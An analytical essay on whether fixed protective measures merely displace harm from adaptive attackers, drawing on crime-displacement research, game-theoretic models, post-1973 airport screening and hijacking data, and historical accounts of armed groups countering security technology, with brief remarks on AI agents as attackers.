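# Adaptive attackers and the limits of fixed protective measures

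## Fixed defences, adaptive attackers and the claim at issue

A metal detector at an airport, a chip in a payment card and a hardened computer network are fixed protective measures, which work the same way every day once installed. A hijacker, card thief or hacker who meets one can look for another target, change method, come back later or try again. Criminologists have studied these reactions since the 1970s, mostly in burglars, vandals and thieves. Economists and political scientists have also studied them in terrorists, and computer scientists in people who attack software and machine-learning systems. These reactions matter more now that AI systems can do some of the attacker's work.

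The pessimistic view of fixed measures comes down to a short argument:

1. A fixed measure protects some points of attack and leaves others unprotected.
2. A capable attacker can find out which are which.
3. Moving to an unprotected point, or trying again at a protected one, costs the attacker little.
4. So the measure shifts harm more than it removes it.

Cryptography and formally verified software test the argument's first premise, because a cipher or a proof may close every route of a given kind and leave no gap to find. Evidence on the second comes from studies of how armed groups learned to beat security equipment and how researchers broke machine-learning defences whose design they knew. Crime figures bear mostly on the third, and evaluations of crime prevention have found that many offenders do not move at all. The closest tests of the conclusion are hijacking records from before and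 after airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, and card-fraud losses from before and after chip cards, because they allow harm to be counted on both the protected and the unprotected side. Tests in which AI models attack a simulated company network show whether the attacker finds a way in and how much effort the search takes.

The first premise fits some measures better than others. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, distinguishes spending that protects only one site from border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect every site when they succeed. A concrete barrier in front of one embassy fits the premise perfectly, while an informer inside the group planning the attack hardly fits it.

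### Terms

Static hardening means protective measures set in advance that do not change in response to an attack. Static defences can be strong, as a bank vault is. The attack surface is the set of all points at which someone can attack a system or a society, and it can grow while the defences stay the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent with access to outside tools, which has a larger attack surface than the model it runs on.

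An adaptive attacker knows or learns what the defence is and changes target, method or timing in response. An example is a burglar who finds a reinforced door and goes to the window instead. Machine learning research uses the term more strictly, for an attacker who knows the defence method from the start. According to *Agentic AI Security* (2025), most evaluations of defences for AI agents have left out this kind of attacker.

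An adaptive defence changes in response to the attacks it meets. People may make the change, as when a bank rewrites its fraud rules after a month of heavy fraud, or a machine may make it. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) describes the attitude behind this approach as treating a failure as information for improving the system. The paper still proposes hardening, monitoring and rapid patching for some vulnerabilities. For others, it proposes reconfiguring the system quickly or letting it degrade in a controlled way.

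### Displacement and its opposite

Displacement is the shift of attacks to another place, time, target, method, type of offence or offender after a protective measure is introduced. *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, a 1994 paper by the criminologists Clarke and Weisburd, credits T. A. Reppetto with first describing, in 1976, all of these except the change of offender. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, lists all six. Most of the examples below come from its review of crime-prevention studies.

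- **Place.** Police clear a drug market out of a residential street and the dealers set up somewhere more remote.
- **Time.** Offenders work out that an extra foot patrol is temporary and wait for it to end.
- **Target.** Householders mark their belongings. Burglaries of homes fall, and burglaries of businesses rise.
- **Method.** Residents fit more secure doors and burglars change the way they break in.
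- **Type of offence.** Homes get anti-burglary devices, and thefts of vehicles and bicycles, thefts from the person and robberies all go up.
- **Offender.** Rotterdam's port tightens its security, and port employees become involved in cocaine trafficking by supplying information or access cards.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American source of guidance for police forces, calls the Rotterdam case replacement rather than displacement. It reserves "displacement" for changes that offenders make so that they can continue offending. The choice of label matters little when counting harm.

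The importance of displacement depends on how bad the displaced crime is. The Center calls displacement benign when the new crimes are fewer, less serious or fall on less vulnerable people, and malign when the move makes things worse. In its example, a measure prevents 100 crimes in one area and 50 more occur in another. The measure still works despite the large displacement, because there are 50 fewer crimes in all. But displacement can also go undetected. Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Ken Pease, who pointed out that if some burglars turn to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing, even total displacement would be hidden by the normal variation in crime rates.

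Sometimes attacks also fall where nobody applied the measure. Clarke and Weisburd named this diffusion of benefits. One university installed cameras covering three of its four car parks, and thefts and vandalism fell from 138 incidents to 65 in the following year. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that they fell just as much in the car park the cameras did not cover.

Clarke and Weisburd trace diffusion to two processes. In deterrence, offenders overestimate the risk of getting caught. A bus fleet in the north of England had live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on another three, and vandalism declined sharply across the whole fleet. Caller-ID had a similar effect in New Jersey, where annoying phone calls fell by about 20% although only 1 or 2% of customers had the device. The other is discouragement, in which the reward no longer seems worth the effort.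 Coin-fed gas and electricity meters had attracted burglars to a British housing estate. Replacing the meters only in homes that had already been burgled reduced burglaries throughout the estate, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding cash.

The argument fails for a different reason in each case. The vandals could not tell which buses had cameras, so the second premise was false of them. The burglars could have gone from house to house until they found a meter, but that had become too much work, so the third premise was false of them. Either failure may be temporary. Clarke and Weisburd concede that offenders may resume offending once they learn how small the risk really is, as happened after some crackdowns on drunk driving. An attacker able to check all 80 buses would learn within a day which ones had cameras.

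### One attacker, three targets

How far an attacker shifts to other targets depends on how much he values them and how hard it is to switch. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) models the choice as a game. The defender spends first, without knowing which targets the attacker prefers. The attacker then sees the defences and picks the target with the highest expected payoff, *a* × *p*, where *a* is the target's value to him and *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds.

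Suppose three targets are worth 10, 8 and 3 to an attacker, and all are undefended, so *p* is 1 for each. He attacks the first. The defender then hardens it so that only one attack in five succeeds, which cuts its expected worth to 2. If the attacker loses nothing by switching, he moves to the second target, and the measure has reduced his gain from 10 to 8.

Suppose instead that switching costs him 7 in travel, new tools and time spent learning. The second target now nets him 8 − 7 = 1 and the third a loss, while the hardened target still yields 2, so he stays where he is. His gain has fallen from 10 to 2, although the measure is the same as before. The break-even point is a switching cost of 6, the difference between 8 and 2.

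The number of attacks he plans also matters. Some obstacles to switching, such as having to learn a new method, arise only once. An attacker who plans two attacks then gets 16 − 7 = 9 by moving and 4 by staying, so he moves. A one-off obstacle that keeps an occasional offender from switching may therefore do little to stop a frequent one.

The argument also needs the assumption that the unprotected targets are worth almost as much to the attacker as the protected one. If the second target in the example were worth 3 instead of 8, all three premises would still hold, since the attacker sees everything and can switch targets without penalty, but hardening the first target would reduce his gain from 10 to 3. Bier's illustrations are cases where the extra assumption is plausible. If an expensive technology made buildings invulnerable, and only those of more than 100 storeys got it, terrorists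 could attack buildings of 99 storeys instead. Screening containers at the ports that ship 80% of those entering the United States may achieve nothing if attackers can use the ports that ship the other 20%.

Bier's own model has no cost of switching targets, but it does have a cost *K* of attacking at all, which includes the direct expense, the expected retaliation and anything else the attacker gives up. He attacks only if he expects to gain more than *K* from some target. If *K* is 9 and switching is free, the attacker in the example would have struck the first target before the hardening, for a gain of 10, but would strike nothing after it, because the most he could gain is 8. A fixed measure can therefore prevent all the harm even when switching is free, provided that attacking was barely worthwhile to begin with.

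All these numbers are from the attacker's point of view. The defender may rank the targets differently, and Bier shows that hardening can then backfire, because making one target very secure can push attacks onto something the defender values more. Owners who each protect only their own building make this worse, since their defences work partly by diverting the attacker to a neighbour. However, if attackers watch the defences and respond to them, a defender can steer them towards less damaging targets, and in Bier's basic model the defender does better by announcing the defences than by hiding them.

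That seems to conflict with the bus example, where the protection depended on the vandals' ignorance. But Bier allows for exceptions. The result assumes that a defender can divide protection as finely as he likes, and it may not hold for things that come in whole units, such as air marshals, when there are too few for every flight. Cameras on buses are similar. Bier also leaves out attackers who prefer a well-defended target for the challenge, as some hackers do.

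### One target, many tries

An attacker who remains after a failed attempt can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Even against a defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 (*p* = 0.01), the attacker has a 63% chance of getting through within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 500.

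This assumes that failing is free. Let each failure instead carry a 10% chance of ending the campaign, because the police arrest the attacker, an administrator locks him out or his money is gone. Call that chance *q*, and call his chance of eventual success *S*. On any try he either succeeds, or fails and survives to face the same position again, so

*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*S*, which gives *S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

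With these numbers, the attacker's chance of eventual success is 0.01 / 0.109, or about 9%, even though he may try as often as he likes. His campaign lasts nine tries on average. The result is very sensitive to *q*. If a failure ends the campaign only 1% of the time, his chance of eventual success is 50%, and at 0.1% it is 91%. A defence that rarely catches attackers therefore has to be much better at keeping them out.

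The case for worrying about AI attackers rests largely on these quantities. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that computer security has long depended on a shortage of skilled attackers, who either concentrated on a few rich targets or used generic tools against thousands. They argue that AI agents can probe thousands of systems at almost no additional cost, so even a low success rate is profitable, and can change their approach when they encounter a security measure. In the terms used above, *n* becomes very large and *q* close to zero.

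This position paper supports these points more by economic argument than by measurement. It also concerns attackers who want the largest total profit from many victims and do not mind which of them pay. Someone who needs to get into one specific network cannot spread his failures over thousands of others, and each failure may alert the same defender, so *q* could be large for him.

Real tries are seldom independent, in large part because attackers learn from failure. Suppose a system has 100 possible ways in, and only one works. An attacker who picks at random each time and forgets what he has tried has a 63% chance of getting in within 100 tries, while one who crosses off each failure is certain to get in. After 50 tries, the chances are about 39% for the forgetful attacker and 50% for the other. A failure often rules out more than one route, since an error message or a delay may eliminate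 a dozen others at once. As the attacker learns, *p* rises from one try to the next, so the simple formula understates the danger.

Defenders can learn from the same failures. A blocked attempt reveals what the attacker is after and how he works, and if defenders use this information to make repairs, *p* falls. Under purely static hardening they don't use it, so only the attacker improves.

Tries can also depend on each other in a way that favours a fixed defence. An average success rate of 1% may mean that one system in a hundred has a flaw that lets attackers in every time, while the other 99 have none. Ten thousand tries at one of the 99 would then all fail. Before applying the formula to a real defence, one has to know whether the 1% is the chance that each try succeeds against any system or the share of systems that have such a flaw.

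### Agents, and societies that adapt

AI could do much of the learning that an adaptive defence needs, which raises the question of whether it has to be an agent to do so. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as things that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. It divides agency into three components, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. Affordances are the actions open to the system; a person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent and have none. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge.

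The middle component is the subtlest. On this account, a classifier trained only to fit its data has no goal, but one whose designers give one class twice as much weight as another has a preference. A language model trained only to predict human text also has no goal, but a user can write a goal into its input and carry out whatever it proposes, and the user and model together then behave like an agent.

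A non-agentic AI answers questions or performs bounded functions without goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues hold that an AI needs all three components to pose the dangers they fear, chiefly the loss of human control, so removing any one would eliminate most of the risk. Their proposed Scientist AI, which only estimates how probable an answer is, is designed to have no goals and very few affordances. An adaptive attacker is an agent by definition, since he changes his actions to get what he wants, but it does not follow that an adaptive defence must also be an agent.

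People and institutions can adapt as well, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for how they might. Much of AI safety policy tries to control what AI systems can do and who can get them. Societal adaptation takes those capabilities and their spread as given and tries to reduce the resulting harm. It can do this at three points, which the paper illustrates with a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing messages (fraudulent emails tailored to their recipients) to get a company's secrets.

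To *avoid* the harmful use, companies make their staff's names and contact details harder to find, and the state makes the threat of punishment credible. To *defend* against the emails once they are sent, a company trains its employees to spot them and lets very few people open the most sensitive files. To *remedy* the damage after a theft, it can rely on false documents planted in advance among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot trust what he has bought. In Bier's terms, avoidance mostly raises the cost of attacking, defence lowers the chance of success, and remedies reduce the loss. Some remedies, such as compensation for victims, do not reduce what the thief gains, so they give him no reason to go elsewhere.

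Many of these measures are static on their own. A training course, for example, teaches last year's tricks until someone rewrites it. The framework as a whole is not static, because it places the measures in a cycle of three steps: identify and assess the risks, identify and assess possible responses, then carry out the chosen responses and measure how well they work. The results feed back into the first step, and Bernardi and colleagues intend society to repeat the cycle continually. They call the capacity to do this resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word more broadly to include how well a society withstands a shock and recovers from it, and judges current efforts to build resilience to AI uneven and largely untested.

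Whether such a cycle can keep up with an attacker depends on how long each round takes. Bernardi and colleagues themselves cite the example of smoking, in which measures to reduce it came decades after people widely understood the harm.

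## Airport metal detectors and aircraft hijacking, from 1973

From 5 January 1973, every airline in the United States had to search all passengers and their hand luggage electronically for weapons. Airlines had begun voluntarily using metal detectors in November 1969, but only on passengers who fitted a behavioural profile of a hijacker. For a while this seemed to work. Koerner (2013), in *The Skies Belong to Us*, counts one hijacking in American airspace in January 1970 and one in February. Cleaners found guns and knives in the potted plants outside terminals, where would-be hijackers may have dumped them after reading the notices about screening. Hijackings later increased again. In February 1972 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to screen everyone, but its rule, which the US National Academies quote, let them choose the method, and a behavioural profile alone was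 enough.

Within weeks after the January deadline, the FAA also required local police at every passenger checkpoint, and Cuba, long the favourite destination of American hijackers, agreed with the United States that each country would return hijackers or put them on trial. Researchers cannot separate the effects of three measures introduced so close together from hijacking counts alone. In research on this period, "metal detectors" usually means all three measures.

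The yearly counts below come from *Worldwide Civil Aviation Hijackings* (2011), by the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics.

| Aircraft registered in | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 | 25 | 26 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Other countries | 49 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 17 | 13 | 14 |

The average number of American hijackings, including failed attempts, fell by 87% between 1970–72 and 1973–76, and the foreign average fell by 56%. All three American attempts in 1974 failed, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Worldwide Criminal Acts Involving Civil Aviation*, while four of the 17 foreign ones succeeded.

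### How many hijackings the measures prevented

The economist William Landes made the first serious estimate. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, fitted an equation to American hijackings up to the end of 1972, relating their frequency to the chance of capture, the chance of prison after capture and the length of the sentence. He then ran the equation forward to the third quarter of 1976 as if there had been no compulsory screening and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level. It predicted between 41 and 60 hijackings on top of the 11 that took place. (His conclusion gives the upper figure as 67.)

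Hijacking might have declined anyway if it was a fad. It had risen and fallen abroad too, with 174 foreign hijackings in 1968–72 and 56 in the years that followed. To test this, Landes added the number of foreign hijackings to his equation as a measure of the fad's strength. He estimated that halving the fad's strength during the peak years would have reduced American hijackings by 19 to 23, while raising the average chance of capture from 45% to 80% would have reduced them by 68 to 78. The lower forecasts in his range, 41 and 50, already account for the fad.

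There were other signs of decline before 1973. The share of American hijackers heading for Cuba had dropped from 96% in 1969 to 25% in 1972. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom and vanished, but 17 imitators then failed, and three of them were shot dead. Landes thought this record was enough to discourage further attempts by the end of 1972. But his forecast already allows for a substantial decline, since it implies 14 to 19 hijackings a year without the new measures, compared with 26 in 1972. Hijackings actually dropped to about three a year, starting in the quarter when the measures were introduced, which is hard to explain by hijacking going out of fashion.

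Landes estimated that screening cost a net $194 million over the period, or $3.2 million to $9.3 million for each hijacking prevented, excluding the time passengers spent in queues. He counted only hijackings, so his study cannot show whether people who gave up on hijacking attacked other targets instead.

### Whether terrorists switched to other attacks

In *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, the economist Walter Enders and the international relations specialist Todd Sandler (2001) treat a terrorist group much like a household with a budget. The group has limited money, people and time, and it divides them among types of attack so that the last dollar spent on each brings the same expected gain. Metal detectors make hijackings require more of these resources, so the group carries out fewer hijackings and more attacks of other kinds.

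To test this, Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly counts of different types of attack from 1968 to 1988. The counts cover transnational terrorism, meaning attacks that involve people, targets or institutions from more than one country, and they come from a chronology compiled mostly from press reports. Earlier studies had taken one type of attack at a time and looked for a change in its level after a new policy. Enders and Sandler modelled several types together with a method called vector autoregression, in which the count of each type depends on recent counts of that type and of all the others. For hijackings *h* and kidnappings *k* in quarter *t*, a simple version is

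*h*(*t*) = *a*₁ + *b*₁*h*(*t*−1) + *d*₁*k*(*t*−1) + *c*₁*D*(*t*) + error

*k*(*t*) = *a*₂ + *b*₂*h*(*t*−1) + *d*₂*k*(*t*−1) + *c*₂*D*(*t*) + error

The policy is represented by *D*, which is 0 in every quarter before the metal detectors were introduced and 1 in every quarter after. If *c*₁ is negative and *c*₂ is positive, hijackings fell and kidnappings rose when the detectors arrived, as expected if attackers substituted kidnappings for hijackings.

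A policy's immediate effect can differ from its lasting one. For hijackings alone, if *c*₁ is −3 and *b*₁ is 0.5, there are three fewer hijackings in the first quarter than before. In the second quarter there are 4.5 fewer: three from the policy and 1.5 from the previous quarter's fall. The total reduction settles at 3 / (1 − 0.5) = 6 per quarter. The terms linking one type of attack to another work the same way, so a measure aimed at aircraft can affect kidnappings for years.

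Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. Fortifying American embassies had a similar effect in the long run, with fewer barricade missions and more assassinations. The embassy result is easier to believe because both kinds of attack targeted embassy staff, and attackers who could no longer get into the building killed staff when they left it.

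For the size of the shift, the best source is a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that assembles evidence on social policy. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven evaluations that met a moderate standard of rigour. Five of these dealt with airport security. Pooling their results gave the following changes per period, which was usually a quarter:

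| Outcome | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Other terrorist attacks | +6.75 | +3.68 to +9.82 |
| All findings together | −0.96 | −2.91 to +1.00 |

The last row, roughly zero, is an average of separate findings, not the net change in terrorism. Some findings cover kinds of attack and others cover attacks that caused deaths or injuries, so one kidnapping that ended in a death could count under two headings. Lum and colleagues warn that they pooled the results for illustration only. The findings are also not fully independent, because Enders and Sandler worked on 13 of the 16 that the review plots for airport security, and all but Landes's draw mainly on versions of the same chronology.

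Enders later made a stronger claim. *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama article by Bocchino, reports that he found a one-for-one substitution into kidnappings and other hostage-takings, so that the detectors changed the number of hijackings but not the number of terrorist incidents. The pooled averages of 6.25 and 6.75 are close, but too imprecise to confirm this. At opposite ends of the two confidence intervals, anywhere from 0.4 to 3 extra attacks could have replaced each hijacking. The 6.75 is also an average over several types of attack, while the claim concerns their sum. The pooled results support some increase in other attacks after 1973, but they do not establish how many replaced each hijacking.

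### Terrorists and other hijackers

Most hijackers were not terrorists. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, assembled records of 1,101 attempts worldwide from 1931 to 2003 and analysed in detail 826 of them from the years up to 1985. They classed a hijacking as terrorist if the hijackers made political, economic, religious or social demands, and only 123 met this definition. Many of the other hijackers wanted a flight to Cuba or a ransom, some were seeking asylum, and some were mentally ill.

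Dugan and colleagues measured the days between successive hijacking attempts rather than counting hijackings per quarter. They then estimated how each policy changed the hazard, the rate at which new attempts occur. After the measures of early 1973, the hazard fell by 80% for flights from American airports and by 63% for non-terrorist hijackings worldwide. The estimated 47% fall for terrorist hijackings was not statistically significant.

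Dugan and colleagues conclude that the policies did not affect terrorists, but their data are too limited to show this. With so few terrorist cases, the estimate is compatible with anything from a 76% fall to a 17% rise. The difference between the two groups of hijackers could also easily be due to chance (*z* = 0.78, where the usual threshold is about 2), and they call this weak support. It is safer to conclude that the detectors clearly stopped many ordinary hijackers and may or may not have stopped terrorists.

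This is a problem for the claim that terrorists switched from hijacking to other attacks. A fall of 6.25 hijackings a quarter is 25 a year, and terrorist hijackings could hardly have dropped by that much when Dugan and colleagues found only 123 over several decades. American airports, where the fall was steepest, had seen only five. The chronology used in the substitution studies probably includes many hijackings that Dugan and colleagues would not call terrorist. If so, part of the apparent switch happened because fugitives and extortionists stopped hijacking aircraft while political groups, who were different people, took more hostages on the ground.

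Political groups had reasons unrelated to metal detectors for turning to other kinds of hostage-taking. Enders and Sandler note in their 2001 paper that terrorism became more international after the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, and that left-wing and Palestinian groups trained together and copied each other's tactics. The data for 1968 to 1988 contain only five years before the detectors and sixteen after. Any type of attack that spread during the 1970s, for whatever reason, would tend to have a higher average after 1973, and the variable *D*, which marks the period with detectors, could include that increase in their estimated effect. A general surge in terrorism should also have raised hijackings, yet they fell while other hostage-taking rose, which supports substitution. This argument holds only if the hijackers and the hostage-takers were the same people, and quarterly totals do not identify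 them.

A more direct test is to follow the groups that had attacked aviation before 1973. Among those groups there are signs of both displacement and diffusion of benefits, depending on the type of attack, the target and the weapon.

Fewer successful hijackings also meant fewer examples to copy. Dugan and colleagues found that the next attempt came sooner after a run of successes, but not after a run of attempts in general. After early 1973, hijackings from American airports had an estimated 5% chance of success, down from 30%. Dugan and colleagues also cite the sociologist Robert Holden, who calculated that each successful ransom hijacking in the United States had led to two more attempts on average, and that American cases encouraged ransom hijackings abroad. American screening may therefore have protected passengers in other countries. It cannot explain the whole foreign decline, since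 airports elsewhere gradually installed their own detectors.

### New methods and later measures

American hijackings rose again to 21 in 1980 and 17 in 1983. Some of the new hijackers carried weapons that a metal detector does not register. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Aircraft Hijackings and Other Criminal Acts Against Civil Aviation* (1983) describes a man who took an Air Florida flight to Cuba in February 1982 with a cigarette lighter and a plastic bottle of what smelled like petrol. Two months later, three men on a Delta flight poured petrol from plastic containers over the floor and seats and also reached Cuba. Whether they chose petrol because of the detectors is unknown, but it got past them. (How armed groups work out such methods and pass them on is a subject of its own.)

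The United States had no hijackings from 1992 to 2000. On 11 September 2001, 19 men got through the checkpoints, seized four airliners and caused 2,996 deaths, by the count in Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today*. Governments and airlines responded with reinforced cockpit doors and much tighter screening. In December 2001 a passenger tried to light explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight to Miami, and screeners began to examine shoes. In August 2006 British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, and airports restricted liquids.

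Each of these measures is fixed, but the system as a whole adapts slowly, with about one new measure for each attack or plot that comes to light. The restrictions on liquids came 24 years after the petrol hijackings had shown that dangerous liquids could pass a checkpoint. The shoe and liquid rules each deal with one way of carrying explosives, while a locked cockpit door keeps a hijacker from the controls whatever weapon he has. That may be why the door looks more durable, although hijacking became rare after several changes at once, so the drop in the counts cannot be attributed to any one of them.

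Later measures had drawbacks beyond the money spent on them. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, estimate that screening checked baggage reduced American passenger numbers by about 6%, and by about 9% on flights from the fifty busiest airports.

### Whether total harm fell

The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site rates metal detectors and airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. But total harm also depends on the attacks that replaced hijackings, which were usually not deadly before 1973. Our World in Data counts 305 hijackings worldwide from 1968 to 1972, with 46 people killed. At that rate, the 41 to 60 hijackings in Landes's forecast would have killed six to nine people. Hijacking was becoming more dangerous, however, with 25 of the 46 deaths in 1972. At roughly the 1972 rate, the forecast implies 18 to 27 deaths.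 A few dozen extra assassinations would have killed as many people as screening saved, though thousands of passengers would still have avoided being taken hostage.

Sandler has worried about this kind of trade-off. According to the NSF, the American science funding agency, he concluded that when terrorists bypass facilities and attack people instead, there may be fewer incidents but greater harm to people.

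Harm from hijackers who wanted transport or money almost certainly fell. Someone who wanted a flight to Cuba could not get one by kidnapping a diplomat, and someone after a ransom who robbed banks instead would at least not have held a planeload of passengers. It is uncertain whether harm from political groups fell, and they may have killed more people, because a kidnapping or an assassination could serve their purpose about as well as a hijacking. Fortunately, most of the hijackers targeted by the American measures wanted transport or money.

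## How armed groups learned to defeat security measures

Adapting to a new defence is harder for an armed group than for a hijacker working alone, who only has to change his own plans when he hears about metal detectors. The member who runs into the defence may be unable to work out a way round it, and someone else may carry out the next attack. The group therefore has to pass what he noticed on to other people and retain it even if the police catch him.

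*Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), by Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, divides this kind of learning into four activities: acquiring information, interpreting it, distributing it within the group and storing it. Its main example is how the Provisional IRA learned to use mortars during its violent campaign to end British rule in Northern Ireland, which lasted from 1969 until a ceasefire in 1997. The members who fired the mortars could judge and improve their own tactics without telling anyone. But when the weapons failed, word probably had to reach the group's engineers, who could interpret the failure.

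A group can learn with little effort by watching other groups, but it sees only the results of their operations. It can also hire experts, find documents or study its own failures. Jemaah Islamiyah, an Islamist group in Southeast Asia, planted 38 bombs on Christmas Eve 2000, and almost half of them failed to go off. Its later bombings were much more reliable. New groups keep most of what they know in their members' heads, while older ones also put it into manuals and specialised units, so that losing one person matters less.

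Jackson and colleagues chose five groups known for innovation, so their cases show how groups learn but not how many succeed. Many fail to learn. The Tupac Katari Guerrilla Army in Bolivia, which had about 100 members, lasted only two years because it never learned to survive the capture of its leaders. Other groups disbanded or vanished after one or a few attacks.

### Four responses to a new defence

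RAND's *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), by Jackson, Chalk and colleagues, examines how armed groups dealt with security technology in four conflicts. Its cases are the IRA, Jemaah Islamiyah, several Palestinian groups, and the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka. It sorts their responses into four kinds, which the groups often combined:

- A group can change how it operates. When security forces looked for people who fitted a profile, the groups in all four conflicts used people who did not fit it.
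- It can change its equipment. The Tamil Tigers used satellite phones because they knew that the Sri Lankan government could not monitor them.
- It can avoid the defence. Jemaah Islamiyah responded to controls on its finances by trying to move money through the Philippines and Thailand, which were more permissive.
- It can attack the defence. In 1992 the IRA bombed the forensic science laboratory that examined evidence against its members, and damaged it badly.

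The first three are forms of displacement, but the last targets the defence itself. The police in Northern Ireland ran a confidential phone line for tips and said that 500 of the calls had been useful. The IRA used the line to lure police and soldiers into ambushes. An early IRA leader wrote that many soldiers came to mistrust the line as a result, which would have made honest calls less useful too.

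Armed groups sometimes left a defence alone even though they could have defeated it. The Sri Lankan government protected important buildings with barriers that kept vehicles at a distance. The Tamil Tigers had the skill and resources to overcome these with larger bombs, but made little effort to do so. RAND suggests they feared that killing many bystanders would provoke a backlash abroad, where they raised money. The IRA did turn to larger bombs, and damaged the homes of people whose support it wanted. A plain concrete barrier can therefore deter attackers who know how to defeat it, if defeating it would mean losing something they value more than the target.

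The study found counters to most of the technologies it examined. However, it relied on public sources and interviews, and it acknowledges that some technologies probably worked without anyone publishing that they had.

### British forces and the IRA

The longest series of measures and countermeasures between the IRA and the British army involved radio-controlled bombs. By the mid-1970s the army was transmitting signals meant to set the bombs off early, and it later developed equipment to jam the IRA's signals. The IRA changed its signals, the army adjusted its equipment, and the IRA changed its signals again. The IRA also returned to older methods that did not depend on radio, and in some places it switched from bombs to sniping.

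RAND's account gives the order of these moves but seldom how long each took. Some responses were slow. At one stage the IRA's bombs stopped going off, and the group had no practical way to find out why. It had to try one change after another until something worked, which took a good deal of time and effort. The IRA learned less from a bomb that did not explode than the attacker in the earlier example learned from a failure, which let him rule out at least one of his 100 possible ways in. The cause could have been jamming, a faulty part or a mistake by the person who planted the bomb.

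Other measures were easy to plan around because they never varied. British law allowed the police to hold suspects for seven days without charge, so the IRA trained its members to resist questioning for seven days. The training would have been much less useful if the police could have extended the detention.

Security measures could still slow the IRA after it had learned to defeat them. Members had to search buildings, vehicles and weapons for listening devices before using them. They could get a car past the security forces' vehicle database only if they prepared it carefully, and they did not always have time. Brendan Hughes, a senior IRA member, said that the technology had brought the organisation almost to a standstill. RAND's interviewees thought the extra work mattered more in Britain, where the IRA operated in small, isolated cells, than in Northern Ireland, where it had enough people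 to absorb the work.

### Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan

The contest over roadside bombs in Iraq moved faster and is better documented. The US Army set up a small task force on the bombs in 2003, and soldiers soon had jammers. The Washington Times (2005) reported that by April 2005 insurgents had adapted by using signals that were harder to jam or by doing without radio. Heavier armour also had limits. Atkinson (2007) recounts in *You can't armor your way out of this problem* that on 3 August 2005 the deadliest roadside bomb American troops encountered in Iraq exploded under a 26-ton armoured carrier. Pentagon analysts concluded that a bomb of this kind could destroy any US combat vehicle.

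Defenders also had to acquire, share and store knowledge. Extracts from Atkinson's reporting in Small Wars Journal describe a huge spreadsheet of the radio frequencies insurgents were using, perhaps the most important document in Baghdad in the spring of 2006. In some areas, 70% of bombs were still radio-controlled a year after insurgents had learned to get round the jammers. Many bomb-makers either had not heard of the new methods or did not find them worth the trouble.

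In February 2006 the Pentagon created a permanent agency, the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO). Two years later it had 3,000 staff and was spending more than $4 billion a year, according to *House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008). Its director, Lieutenant General Thomas Metz, told Congress that delivering new equipment normally took four to 24 months. Training could change much faster. *On the Enduring Capabilities of a Counter-IED Organization* (Metz, 2008) reports that a course on homemade explosives began 22 days after the agency noticed that troops needed one.

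Insurgents could match the faster end of that range. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2018) describes a device that set off buried bombs ahead of coalition vehicles in Afghanistan. Both the device and the insurgents' answer to it appeared between 2006 and 2007. JIEDDO spent $2.3 billion on a jammer, and insurgents switched to another kind of trigger that cost about as much as the old one.

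The Russian and Ukrainian armies have since gone through a similar sequence with drones in Ukraine. Each side jammed the radio links between the other's drones and their pilots, and each changed frequencies in response. From 2024, Russian and then Ukrainian units also flew drones controlled through an optical fibre, which radio jamming does not affect. Unlike the IRA, both sides are states, which can train operators openly and order a successful design from a factory.

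### Casualties per bomb

Official and military figures suggest that the average roadside bomb in Iraq did less harm as the war went on. Metz gave one set of figures to Congress, and Jason Shell, a US Navy bomb-disposal officer, gives another in *How the IED Won*, published in War on the Rocks.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs per coalition casualty (Metz) | fewer than 1, June 2003 | more than 9, September 2008 |
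| Attacks per casualty, Iraq (Shell) | 5 | 20 |
| Attacks per casualty, Afghanistan (Shell) | 14 | 11, in 2010 |

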